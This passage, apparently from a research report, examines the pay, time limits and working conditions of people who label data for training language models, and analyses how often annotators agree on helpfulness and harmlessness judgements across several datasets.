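Fear of reprisals could instead lead workers to understate problems, since many of them have signed non-disclosure agreements and most of those quoted asked for anonymity. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting, training and testing happen at several large contractors, but not of how common they are. The report's percentages are also sometimes inconsistent (independent contractors are given as both 19% and 23% of the sample), so small differences between groups mean little.

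### Working against a timer

Many contractors set a time budget for each task, called an "average estimated time". Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet one, more than half (a little over a third of the whole sample) thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason at least occasionally, and a third did so every week.

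The time budget can also determine pay. A Telus worker who reviewed videos for rule violations described being paid for five minutes per video, even if the video was three hours long. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus workers reported, someone who took ten minutes per video would effectively earn $7 an hour.

When hourly pay stops at a time limit for each item, annotators who exceed the limit are in effect paid a fixed amount per item. A dataset paper could truthfully report an hourly wage even though its annotators had the same reason to hurry as people paid per item.

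Scale AI's platform Outlier sometimes had stricter rules, according to a former worker. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker hadn't finished. One project allowed two hours for "adversarial probing", a form of red-teaming, and paid only if the worker got the model to misbehave. A worker who always needs the full two hours and succeeds three times out of four loses a quarter of the nominal wage. Reusing an attack that worked before is the safest way to get paid under such a rule, so the rule would encourage the kind of template attacks that Ganguli and colleagues found in their data.

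The same worker described projects with an average of five minutes to read an essay-length response, grade it and write feedback. At about 240 words a minute, reading a 1,000-word essay once takes just over four minutes.

Raters who skip tasks affect the data even if they label the rest carefully. If the raters who want more time skip the long responses, those responses go to people who think five minutes is enough or don't mind guessing. Checking only the accuracy of a project's most careful raters would not reveal this.

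Raters can also save time by asking another model. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for GlobalLogic, recalled in an interview quoted in the union's report that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of spending up to an hour on independent research. Raters who all rely on Gemini will share its mistakes, which can raise their agreement without making them more accurate. By contrast, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

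All of this is workers' own view of their accuracy. Only timing data or an experiment could show how many labels they would have changed with more time. An example in the union's report shows that a conscientious rater can be confident and still be partly wrong. The rater objected that a model had recommended ginkgo to control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called the advice "completely false". The model may well have overstated the case, but a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology does list ginkgo among the treatments to consider.

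### The raters of Google's models

For *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer (2025) interviewed some of the about 1,400 US raters who worked on Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. General raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Two years earlier, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cited a Bloomberg report that some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour reviewing responses from Bard, Gemini's predecessor.

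The premium for a postgraduate degree was therefore about 25% at the starting rates, but it didn't necessarily pay for specialist judgement. A worker with a PhD told the union's interviewers that the company had recruited experts in areas of biology but gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees, except for one task. According to the same report, Google used to encourage raters to skip responses outside their expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Someone without medical training might then rate a response about drug doses on its clarity and tone, and a reward model would be trained on that rating with no information that the dose had gone unchecked.

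Both the union's report and Fraizer describe a 97% accuracy requirement at GlobalLogic. Neither explains how the company measured accuracy, but the usual method is to compare answers with gold items or a reviewer's verdict. A score based on few items would be very noisy. With 20 checked items, a rater would need to get all 20 right to reach 97%, and someone who is right 97% of the time would manage that only

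$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

of the time. Scores like this can have serious consequences. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had experienced a suspension, most of them without pay, and only 14% found the standards they had to meet completely clear. Under these conditions, a sensible rater tries to guess what the checker wants, even on a project meant to record raters' own preferences.

GlobalLogic also made it harder for raters to consult each other. In early 2025, it banned use of its chat channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to distribute a survey about pay. Fraizer reports that it later forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions. Daily discussion of difficult cases may have helped to improve the BeaverTails labels. Separating raters keeps their errors more independent, but nothing suggests that the company did it for this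 reason.

GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, that February. The resulting complaint to the US National Labor Relations Board alleged that the company had silenced and then dismissed Levario for raising pay issues (Fortune, 2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that the raters were Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions.

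Workers outside GlobalLogic have also complained about training. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries an account in which contractors Uber hired for AI projects, three of whom worked on projects for Google, described chaotic scheduling and a lack of training. Uber and Google did not respond to requests for comment.

### Pay cuts and lawsuits

In November 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce and evaluate training data, ended a project called Musen that paid $21 an hour. It then offered the workers similar roles on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Musen was a project for Meta and employed about 5,000 data labellers at its peak. Mercor told the workers that it had closed Musen because the project's scope had changed.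 In its offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours.

A worker who had done 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 hours a week on Nova to earn the same $630. The company's explanation could therefore be true, and some workers could have kept their weekly income, even though Mercor paid 24% less per hour of labelling.

If the same people did much the same work at both rates, Mercor or Meta could compare their labels before and after the cut. This would be better evidence of how pay affects labelling than anything in the workers' accounts, though still imperfect, because the people who accepted $16 may differ from those who left.

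Workers have also sued Scale AI in the United States. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, summarises their allegations that the company failed to pay them, treated them as contractors when they were employees, and exposed them to traumatic material without adequate protection. Some plaintiffs said they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder, which are typical topics in safety training. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases, but told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and provides mental-health support. It also said its pay bands are clear and its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage.

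Allegations in a lawsuit are unproven, and plaintiffs are even more self-selected than survey respondents. Lawsuits can still help researchers because a court may order a company to disclose its payment records and task timers. However, the five contractor lawsuits against Mercor that the newsletter Breaking Even This Week counted in the first week of April 2026 followed a theft of workers' personal data, so they may contain little about pay or time limits.

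### Kenya and other lower-wage countries

In the best-known case, *Time* magazine found in 2023 that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. Kenyan workers have since organised, and the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had 800 members by October 2025. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes its campaign against low pay for AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa, November 2026) reports that more than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya were seeking accountability for their working conditions.

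Much of this testimony is about content moderation or image labelling. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP about outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies. His account doesn't show what a Kenyan worker earns for comparing two model responses, or how long each comparison takes.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes work closer to preference labelling. An Outlier worker in India spent about five hours a day for three days comparing pairs of answers. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8 were unpaid. At that ratio, a stated wage of $3 an hour comes to about $2 per hour worked.

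AFP also interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. To make $3 an hour, Fuentes would have to complete 60 tasks an hour at the lower rate or 12 at the higher rate.

AFP reports that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement about minimum wages, since one cent for a two-hour task is half a cent an hour. The company may have meant only work with an hourly rate, or the one-cent tasks may be rare. Payment records could resolve the discrepancy.

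### Pay tiers in late 2026

Recruiters now advertise far higher rates for people with professional knowledge. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. A month earlier, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

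Rates for safety work are harder to find. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiled from the platforms' public listings, put the median advertised rate for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. This is a rough guide to what recruiters offer and doesn't show what anyone earned.

| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure | Source |
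|---|---|---|---|
| US data workers, all jobs | $15 (median) | Workers' reports, 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| General rating at GlobalLogic | From $16 | Reported wage, 2025 | Fraizer |
| The same work, usually with a postgraduate degree | $20 or more | Reported wage, 2025 | Fraizer |
| Outlier roles for subject and language experts | $30–50 | Advertised, 2025 | Dawn |
| Red-teaming and AI safety | $90 (median) | Advertised, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
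| Specialised professionals | $100 or more | Recruitment rate, November 2026 | Malone |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | Advertised, October 2026 | PYMNTS |

The lower figures come mostly from workers in 2025 and the higher ones mostly from recruiters in 2026, so the table can't show how much actual earnings differ between the tiers. The job board's medians also varied widely by platform, from $24 an hour on one to $300 on another for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents.

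Higher rates often pay for a different kind of work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, explains that AI companies wanted more than ratings because chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but were still not reliable enough. The companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. These tasks can take hours, so their hourly rates are a poor guide to what developers pay for a quick choice between two responses.

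The same feature describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost work to ChatGPT and then answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The advertisement led to Mercor, which required a background check and monitoring software. Katya wrote prompts, model answers and grading criteria, liked the work and thought it paid well. Two days later the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor soon announced that it had been cancelled. Katya accepted Mercor's next offer, which was to rate chatbot conversations. The induction meeting began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after Katya signed the contract. Worried that this job would disappear too, Katya worked until it was impossible to stay awake.

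Advertised hourly rates don't account for the gaps between projects. Ten hours a week at $45 bring in the same $450 as 30 hours at $15. A worker who expects the tasks to run out also has a reason to keep rating when tired, even if the hourly wage is good and there is no timer.

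## How often annotators agree on helpfulness and harmlessness

In the best-documented projects, two people comparing the same pair of responses picked the same one between 61% and 77% of the time, while chance would give 50%. People agreed more often when judging whether a single response was safe or unsafe, about 82% of the time in the largest of these datasets.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data and among "held-out" labellers who did not. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a postgraduate computer science course relabel 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset, with two students to each item. The table also includes *BeaverTails*, a related project from the same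 university, and Anthropic's review of 1,000 red-team conversations, in which three reviewers rated how well each attack had succeeded.

For projects that published only percentage agreement, the last column gives that figure corrected for chance with kappa's formula. For comparisons, the correction assumes that annotators chose each response equally often.

| Project | Judgement | Who is compared | Reported agreement | Chance level | Chance-corrected |
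|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Better (or more harmful) of two responses | Researchers and crowdworkers, about 320 items | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking of 4–9 responses | Training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The same | Held-out labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| *BeaverTails* | Safe or unsafe | Crowdworkers | 81.68% | 51% | 0.63 |
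| *BeaverTails* | More helpful response | Crowdworkers | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| *BeaverTails* | More harmless response | Crowdworkers | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Sibling project | More helpful response | Crowdworkers | 69.00% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Sibling project | More harmless response | Crowdworkers | 66.53% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Sibling project | Better response overall | Crowdworkers | 61.65% | 50% | 0.23 |
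| Anthropic's red-team review | Success of attack, five points | Attacker and three reviewers | Kappa only | – | 0.32 |
| Anthropic's red-team review | Success of attack, yes or no | Attacker and three reviewers | Kappa only | – | 0.49 |
| Anthropic's red-team review | Success of attack, yes or no | Three reviewers | Kappa only | – | 0.55 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better response, or neither | Postgraduates | 59% | 36% | 0.40 (weighted) |
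| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Quality of one response, 1–5 | Postgraduates | 36% identical | About 20% | 0.48 (weighted) |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures for comparisons is smaller than it looks. With about 320 items, Anthropic's 63% has a margin of error of at least five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor next to OpenAI's, but they also suspected an unlucky sample, because their preference model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several points worse on these items than on the full test set. Anthropic's crowdworkers also had information the researchers lacked, because they had written the conversations and knew what they wanted from the model. At OpenAI, most of the requests came from customers, so both labellers read them as outsiders, and OpenAI told them to skip very unclear requests.

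Agreement of 73% may also be close to the most that careful people can reach. Ouyang and colleagues compare their result with an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, plus or minus four points.

Agreement also depends on whether annotators can call a tie. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could answer "neither", and chose it in about 20% of their judgements. Their 59% agreement is lower than the *BeaverTails* figures, but they picked opposite responses on only 19% of items. They agreed on between 67% and 76% of the items where both chose a side. The exact figure depends on how often both answered "neither", which the paper doesn't report. Annotators who must choose a side will disagree on many pairs that they would otherwise have called equal.

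### Harmlessness compared with helpfulness

Annotators in both Peking University projects agreed slightly less on harmlessness than on helpfulness, by 1.5 percentage points in *BeaverTails* and 2.5 in the sibling project. The *BeaverTails* figure covers more than 360,000 pairs, so the gap is probably not due to chance in which pairs the team used.

Before ranking the responses, annotators saw each one labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and they had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. This should have raised agreement on harmlessness, because two annotators who saw the same labels would have to agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. Agreement on harmlessness was still lower than on helpfulness, so the pairs that the rule didn't settle must have been hard to agree on.

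The helpfulness ranking, though, was simpler than usual. The instructions told annotators to set aside law, morality and even correctness, and judge only whether a response gave the user what they wanted. Someone judging the helpfulness of ordinary medical or legal advice has to consider whether it is correct. All the prompts were also meant to provoke harmful answers, so neither project can show how the two criteria compare on everyday requests.

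Comparing projects would not reliably fill this gap. InstructGPT's labellers, who worked mostly on ordinary customer requests, agreed with each other more often than Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with researchers on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data. But the two companies also differed in recruitment, instructions and the models that wrote the responses, any of which could explain the difference.

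Harm may be hard to judge partly because it depends on how people use the text. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a customer's chatbot, but it can be useful to someone building a filter for toxic language. OpenAI's labellers at first marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about use. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. They judged these questions better, but published no agreement figures to compare them with the old one.

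### Safe-or-unsafe labels compared with rankings

The gap between single labels and rankings is much larger. The same pool of people did both tasks for *BeaverTails*, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.63 on whether a response was safe and 0.22 on which of two responses was more harmless.

Much of the difference probably arises because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and these tend to be similar. In an item from Anthropic's data that Dsouza and Kovatchev reprint, a user keeps asking how to steal a car. One response says that stealing cars is illegal and dangerous, and suggests a taxi app. The other says that it would be illegal and that the law exists for a reason. Almost anyone would call both responses safe, so choosing the safer one is close to a matter of taste.

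A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that responses vary in harmfulness with variance $V$, and that each annotator's impression of a response adds an independent error with variance $E$. Responses to the same prompt share a fraction $c$ of the variation in harmfulness, because some prompts invite much worse answers than others. When two annotators label single responses, their impressions have a correlation of

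$$\rho_{\text{label}} = \frac{V}{V+E}$$

When they compare two responses to the same prompt, the shared part cancels out, but the errors remain:

$$\rho_{\text{rank}} = \frac{(1-c)V}{(1-c)V+E}$$

If everything follows a bell curve and the line between safe and unsafe falls near the middle, the rate of agreement is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

When $c$, the share of variation in harmfulness that lies between prompts, is zero, both tasks produce the same agreement, so comparing responses is no harder in itself than labelling them. The 81.68% agreement on safety labels implies a correlation of 0.84, and the 60.91% on harmlessness rankings implies 0.34. Equally careful annotators would produce both figures if $c$ were about 0.9.

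That share is high, even though a single small language model wrote all the responses in the first *BeaverTails* release. The true share may be lower, and the ranking task may add difficulties of its own. With $c$ at 0.9, the model predicts that only about one pair in seven would contain one safe and one unsafe response, which someone could check against the public data.

The students' labels also suggest that single judgements aren't easier in general. Weighted kappa was 0.48 when Dsouza and Kovatchev asked students to rate the quality of each response, and 0.43 when they asked which response was better and by how much. They also turned each student's pair of ratings into an implied preference, and agreement on these (0.38) was almost the same as on the preferences students stated directly (0.40). The study found no sign that people find comparisons easier than ratings, although researchers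 often prefer comparisons for that reason.

Coarser scales can also raise agreement by hiding differences. In Anthropic's red-team review, Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.49 when the researchers collapsed the five-point scale into success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2). Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so merging them removed that disagreement without changing any ratings. Leaving out the attackers raised kappa further, to 0.55. Attackers knew what they had been trying to provoke and were marking their own work, so it isn't surprising that they rated the results differently.

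High agreement on safe-or-unsafe labels therefore doesn't justify collecting only those labels. Labelling both refusals to the car thief "safe" doesn't show a reward model which one is better, and it has to make that kind of choice once the model being trained rarely produces anything clearly unsafe.

### What instructions change

The sibling project provides the most direct evidence on how instructions affect agreement. Its researchers had annotators relabel the responses from the first round of data collection, giving a single overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was 61.65% on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness when they were ranked separately.

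An overall preference also makes annotators weigh the two criteria against each other. Suppose that they agreed 67.8% of the time (the average of the two separate figures) whenever the criteria pointed the same way, and split evenly whenever they conflicted. If $q$ is the share of pairs with a conflict, then

$$0.678(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.6165$$

and $q$ is about 0.35. So if the two criteria conflicted on about a third of the pairs and annotators had no common view on how to balance them, this alone would explain the drop. A third is plausible when every prompt is provocative, though the researchers did not publish the actual share.

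The comparison is better than most because the responses were the same and only the question changed. But the researchers don't say whether the same people did both versions, in what order, or on how many pairs. Annotators who had practised with separate criteria may have found the combined question strange. The separate questions may not have come naturally either, since the team found in early consultations that crowdworkers could struggle to tell the two criteria apart, and wrote two guides to explain them. The gain of five to seven points therefore reflects both the separate questions and the detailed guides, compared with a single combined preference.

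When annotators score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the trade-off between them is left to developers, who must choose how to combine the two scores in training. This is an improvement if developers are meant to make that decision, since they can make it once and openly. But if annotators are meant to represent the public, it takes away a decision the public might have wanted a say in.

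The redesign of *BeaverTails* appears to have had a much larger effect. Agreement in the researchers' audits rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, though practice and feedback may account for part of the increase.

Annotators and researchers had disagreed about false statements and about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The new guide settled these questions with rules and examples. It classed a wrong answer about what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe, because it had no bearing on safety, law or morality, but a wrong answer about how much salt a person can safely eat as unsafe. On controversial subjects, a response had to stay neutral and give both sides. Annotators could apply these rules without agreeing with them, so part of the rise in agreement means only that they had learned the researchers' policy.

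There is also something odd about the audit figures. If two annotators each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices, each differs from them on 10%, so the two annotators can differ from *each other* on at most 20%. They must agree at least 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

This is close to the 81.68% that the team found on safety labels, but it is inconsistent with the 62.39% and 60.91% on the rankings if the audits measured rankings in the same way. The auditors may have concentrated on safety labels, or they may have judged whether each finished ranking was acceptable, which is an easier standard to meet than independently producing the same ranking. The sibling project used a similar audit and called the result an "approval rate", which fits the second explanation. Approval was at least 90% with separate criteria and below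 80% with the combined preference.

An audit figure of 90% is not comparable to 62% agreement between annotators, even for the same dataset. A developer who sees only the audit might think the rankings are much more reproducible than they are.

Annotators can reach moderate agreement without detailed rules. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions vague, asking for "quality" without defining it, and their students still agreed at least as well as the *BeaverTails* annotators did on rankings. This shows that the length of a guide is a poor predictor of the agreement it will produce. It doesn't show that vague instructions are just as good, because the students had a tie option and a different mixture of prompts.

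### Errors, close calls and real differences

Two annotators can disagree because one made a mistake, because the responses are about equally good, or because the annotators want different things from an assistant. More care or better training could prevent mistakes, and a tie option would deal with most close calls. Developers may want to keep disagreements that come from different values, since they contain useful information.

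Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to separate these cases without asking the annotators anything. They took 21 principles for chatbot behaviour from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, and had the language model GPT-4o decide, one principle at a time, which of two responses followed it better. Each pair then fell into one of three groups:

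- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other. For a user who feels ill, "take an aspirin" might be more helpful, while "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

A mistake is the most natural explanation when an annotator goes against a consensus. Annotators went against the consensus on 28.9% of consensus pairs in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data. In a Peking University dataset related to *BeaverTails*, the rate was 14.4% for overall preferences, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. Principles conflicted on only 15 to 20% of pairs in the two datasets.

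If GPT-4o's judgements are right, mistakes are common and conflicts between values are fairly rare. But there is reason to doubt that the 28.9% consists of mistakes. The annotators never saw the 21 principles and may have cared about something that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o can also misjudge a principle, and its own overall preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when the same model supplies both. It can also miss a conflict by wrongly judging a principle irrelevant.

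Anthropic's task design may have added mistakes, since workers had to pick the *more* harmful response and anyone who forgot this would contradict the principles on every pair. The Peking University annotators passed a test and had detailed guides, while Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly followed their intuitions, but too much else differed to attribute the lower rate to the test or the guides.

The reward model results in the same study suggest that many of the departures were not random. A reward model can't predict which items a distracted worker will get wrong, so training on thousands of labels should average out most careless mistakes. The three reward models that Buyl and colleagues tested on Anthropic's data still went against the consensus on 21 to 23% of pairs. Part of this disagreement presumably came from a pattern in the labels, such as a shared preference that the principles left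 out, but errors by the reward models or GPT-4o could also have contributed.

There is also some evidence of random error. On about 320 items labelled by Anthropic's researchers, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although Bai and colleagues had trained it only to predict crowdworkers' judgements. One would expect this if each worker's labels contained slips that pooling partly removed. People also make many mistakes when there is an intended answer. Another research team found that people scored 75% on average on a set of comparisons Anthropic had designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

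In the relabelling of Anthropic's data, each pair of students judged the same item twice, once by rating the responses separately and once by comparing them. If the item itself is ambiguous, or the two students have different values, they should disagree in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. The size of the students' disagreement in one format had a correlation of just 0.2 with its size in the other.

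They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that the difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. The results are also evidence against firm differences in values being the main cause of disagreement, since a student who strongly prefers frank answers should prefer them in either format. Still, the sets overlap more than unrelated sets of this size would (a little over 0.1), so some items do seem to be persistently contentious. Some disagreements about ratings also arise because one student is stricter than the other. If one student rates two responses 4 and 5 and the other rates them 1 and 2, they differ by three points on each but agree on which is better.

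When the researchers collected extra labels and combined all four judgements of each item, Krippendorff's alpha across the dataset rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. On the ambiguous items it rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which is still no better than chance. Discarding those items would have had much the same effect on the overall figure.

Differences between groups of annotators seem small in the one test that OpenAI ran. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned was common to the labellers. But OpenAI had hired all the labellers through the same two suppliers and given them the same instructions. It also divided them at random, which spreads differences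 in age, politics or nationality across the groups, so this test would hardly detect the effects of those differences.

### The same person asked twice

Repeated judgements make it possible to measure how much of the disagreement is firm. Suppose that on a given item one annotator picks response A with probability $\theta_1$ each time it comes up, and another does so with probability $\theta_2$. The average of their self-consistency is always at least as high as their agreement with each other, and the gap is exactly

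$$(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$$

Two people who both guess have $\theta_1=\theta_2=0.5$. Each repeats their own answer half the time, and they agree with each other half the time, so the gap between self-consistency and agreement is zero. If one always picks A and the other always picks B, both are consistent but they never agree, so the gap is 1. Averaged over many items, the gap measures how much people really differ, and the shortfall from perfect self-consistency measures how unsettled or careless they are.

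Dsouza and Kovatchev come close to measuring both how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. Students' stated preferences matched the preferences implied by their own two ratings on 60% of items. Two different students matched on 59% of items when both stated a preference, and on 54% when their preferences were inferred from ratings. A student was hardly more likely to repeat a choice in another format than to share it with someone else. The weighted kappas are further apart (0.50 within a student, 0.38 to 0.40 between students) because students rarely reversed their own choice completely. The change of format probably lowered self-consistency, so real differences between students may be larger than these figures suggest.

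Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two datasets where people give scores from 0 to 100. PRISM participants score models' responses, and PluriHarms participants score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language-embedding model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

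In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. The average gap between scores was 35 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classified 57% of these 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. Most of the rest seemed to reflect confusion about the task. These percentages apply only to cases already found to be inconsistent, and the classification rests on the researchers' reading of the content. Nobody can tell from a score of 10 for a greeting whether the person had no opinion, was comparing it with a better greeting, or slipped with the mouse.

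PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers examined seven pairs of similar prompts, which 100 annotators had scored. The researchers judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On these, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different technical language.

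In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. An annotator who scores that prompt 20 points higher is being sensible, but the 15-point rule still counts the gap as an inconsistency. Only about 82 of the 240 inconsistencies in PluriHarms can have come from the equivalent pairs, so most came from pairs where people should have given different scores. The 17% is therefore a better guide than the 36% to how often wording changes people's judgement, though it is based on only three pairs of prompts.

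When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered highly inconsistent annotators out of the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average (t = 5.31, p < 0.001). Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65.

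They take this as evidence that inconsistent judgements bias the data towards permissiveness. If so, a developer who keeps every annotator's labels will train a model to be more tolerant of harmful requests than people with settled views would like.

But the scale could produce the same pattern. An annotator who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never have a gap of 15 points, however careless they are, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Annotators who rate nearly everything as very harmful will therefore look consistent, and a filter will keep them. The four unequal pairs make this worse, because the filter penalises people for distinguishing between more and less harmful prompts. Both problems would raise the average harm score of the annotators who remain, even if their judgement were no better.

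Some verdicts would also change if the researchers removed annotators at random. Suppose that six of ten annotators call a prompt harmful and a filter removes five of the ten at random. The chance that the majority switches to "not harmful" is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{1}\binom{4}{4}+\binom{6}{2}\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{66}{252} \approx 26\%$$

Prompts with a larger majority would switch less often. Measuring how much inconsistency contributed to the 18.6% therefore requires comparing it with the result of removing the same number of people at random.

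Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that inconsistent annotators weren't paying attention by reporting that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and were reliable on clear cases. They accept that better statistical models of the noise exist, but argue that a model with more noise parameters still can't separate a missing preference from a weak one, and that errors in one direction don't cancel out. They acknowledge that repeating items costs money, and suggest repeating a small subset. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

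Developers can't avoid inconsistent judgements by recruiting particular kinds of people, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. People from different backgrounds could still hold different views about harm, even if their judgements are equally consistent.

### When agreement is a poor measure of an annotator

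Many projects decide which annotators to keep by checking how often they agree with gold items or with other annotators. Bai and colleagues could not easily do this because each crowdworker held a different conversation, so no two judged the same items. They tried having workers score each other's conversations instead, but the scores tended to penalise workers who chose difficult topics.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that reviewers agree with any author on 95% of comparisons where one response is plainly better, and on 55% of close ones. One author asks for recipes and simple facts, and 80% of the resulting comparisons are plain. Another asks about grief and contested history, and only 30% are. Their expected agreement scores are

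$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 87\%$$

and

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 67\%$$

The two authors judge both kinds of comparison equally well, yet a project with a 75% cutoff would dismiss the second author. Authors who noticed the rule could avoid dismissal by sticking to easy topics.

Anthropic also replaced the models in its interface about once a week in the final stage of the project, and better models produce pairs of responses that are harder to tell apart. An author's agreement could therefore fall from one month to the next even if their judgement stayed the same or improved. The company's preference models also predicted workers' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because good responses take more skill to distinguish, such pairs have similar scores, and there were few of them to learn from. The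 first two reasons would affect human reviewers too.

Fairer scores would compare people on the same items, or at least on items of similar difficulty. OpenAI and the *BeaverTails* team could do this more easily, because their annotators judged responses to prompts the projects supplied. Even then, a score measures how closely a person's answers resemble other people's, so it rewards annotators for predicting the majority.

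Dsouza and Kovatchev counted whichever response a small open language model rated more probable as that model's preference, then measured agreement between pairs of models. Weighted kappa was 0.75 for one pair and above 0.8 for the others, about twice the agreement among the students. Selecting annotators purely for mutual agreement would therefore have favoured the models, even though their choices matched the students' choices less well than the students' choices matched one another.

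## Do specialists and postgraduates label differently from crowdworkers?

Experts and crowdworkers often label the same pair of responses differently, but two experts often disagree as well. In MultiPref, a public dataset with preference labels from both groups, the difference between the groups is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between individuals.

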